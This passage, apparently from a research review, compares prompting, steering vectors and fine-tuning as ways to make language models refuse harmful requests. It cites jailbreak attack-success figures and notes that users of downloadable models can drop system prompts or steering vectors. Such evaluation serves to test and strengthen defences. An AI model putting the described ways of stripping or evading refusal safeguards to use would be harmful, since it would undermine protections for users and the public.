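A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests can steer it, instruct it or train it. In most comparisons, instructions reduce the model's general ability less than steering does. Telling Llama 2 13B to refuse also raised its preference for refusing answers more than the CAA vector did. On Phi-3, O'Brien and colleagues' safety prompt added fewer refusals than their steering but left general ability almost intact. Bodin and colleagues note that comparative studies of steering stress the need for simple baselines, and instructions are one such baseline.

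System prompts and steering vectors offer little protection for models that anyone can download, because a user who runs the model can leave out either one. Only fine-tuning changes the weights that users download. The brittleness of fine-tuning is therefore a poor reason to replace it with steering, which an attacker can remove without any technical work.

On a hosted model, the choice between steering and training is more open. Nguyen and colleagues steered some of the models they had trained, which allows a rough comparison. On Gemma, adding a refusal vector after supervised fine-tuning would reduce attack success from 44% to about 36%, while training with ORPO instead gave 3%. On Qwen, steering reduced it from 35% to about 7%, compared with 19% for ORPO. But this steering was at the layers where Qwen's MMLU accuracy collapsed, so attack success may have fallen partly because the model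 had become less able to answer anything.

Researchers also disagree about whether steering adds anything once a model has been fine-tuned for the same behaviour. For refusal, the CAA results suggest that it doesn't. Panickssery and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse, and adding the vector made its written answers refuse less. But when Nguyen and colleagues steered models that had also just had refusal training, successful attacks fell by 5 to 28 points. The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues derived their vectors from harmful and harmless requests, while the CAA vector came from pairs of answer letters. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same examples, then train one further and add a vector to the other, and compare how often they refuse harmful requests at the same over-refusal rate.
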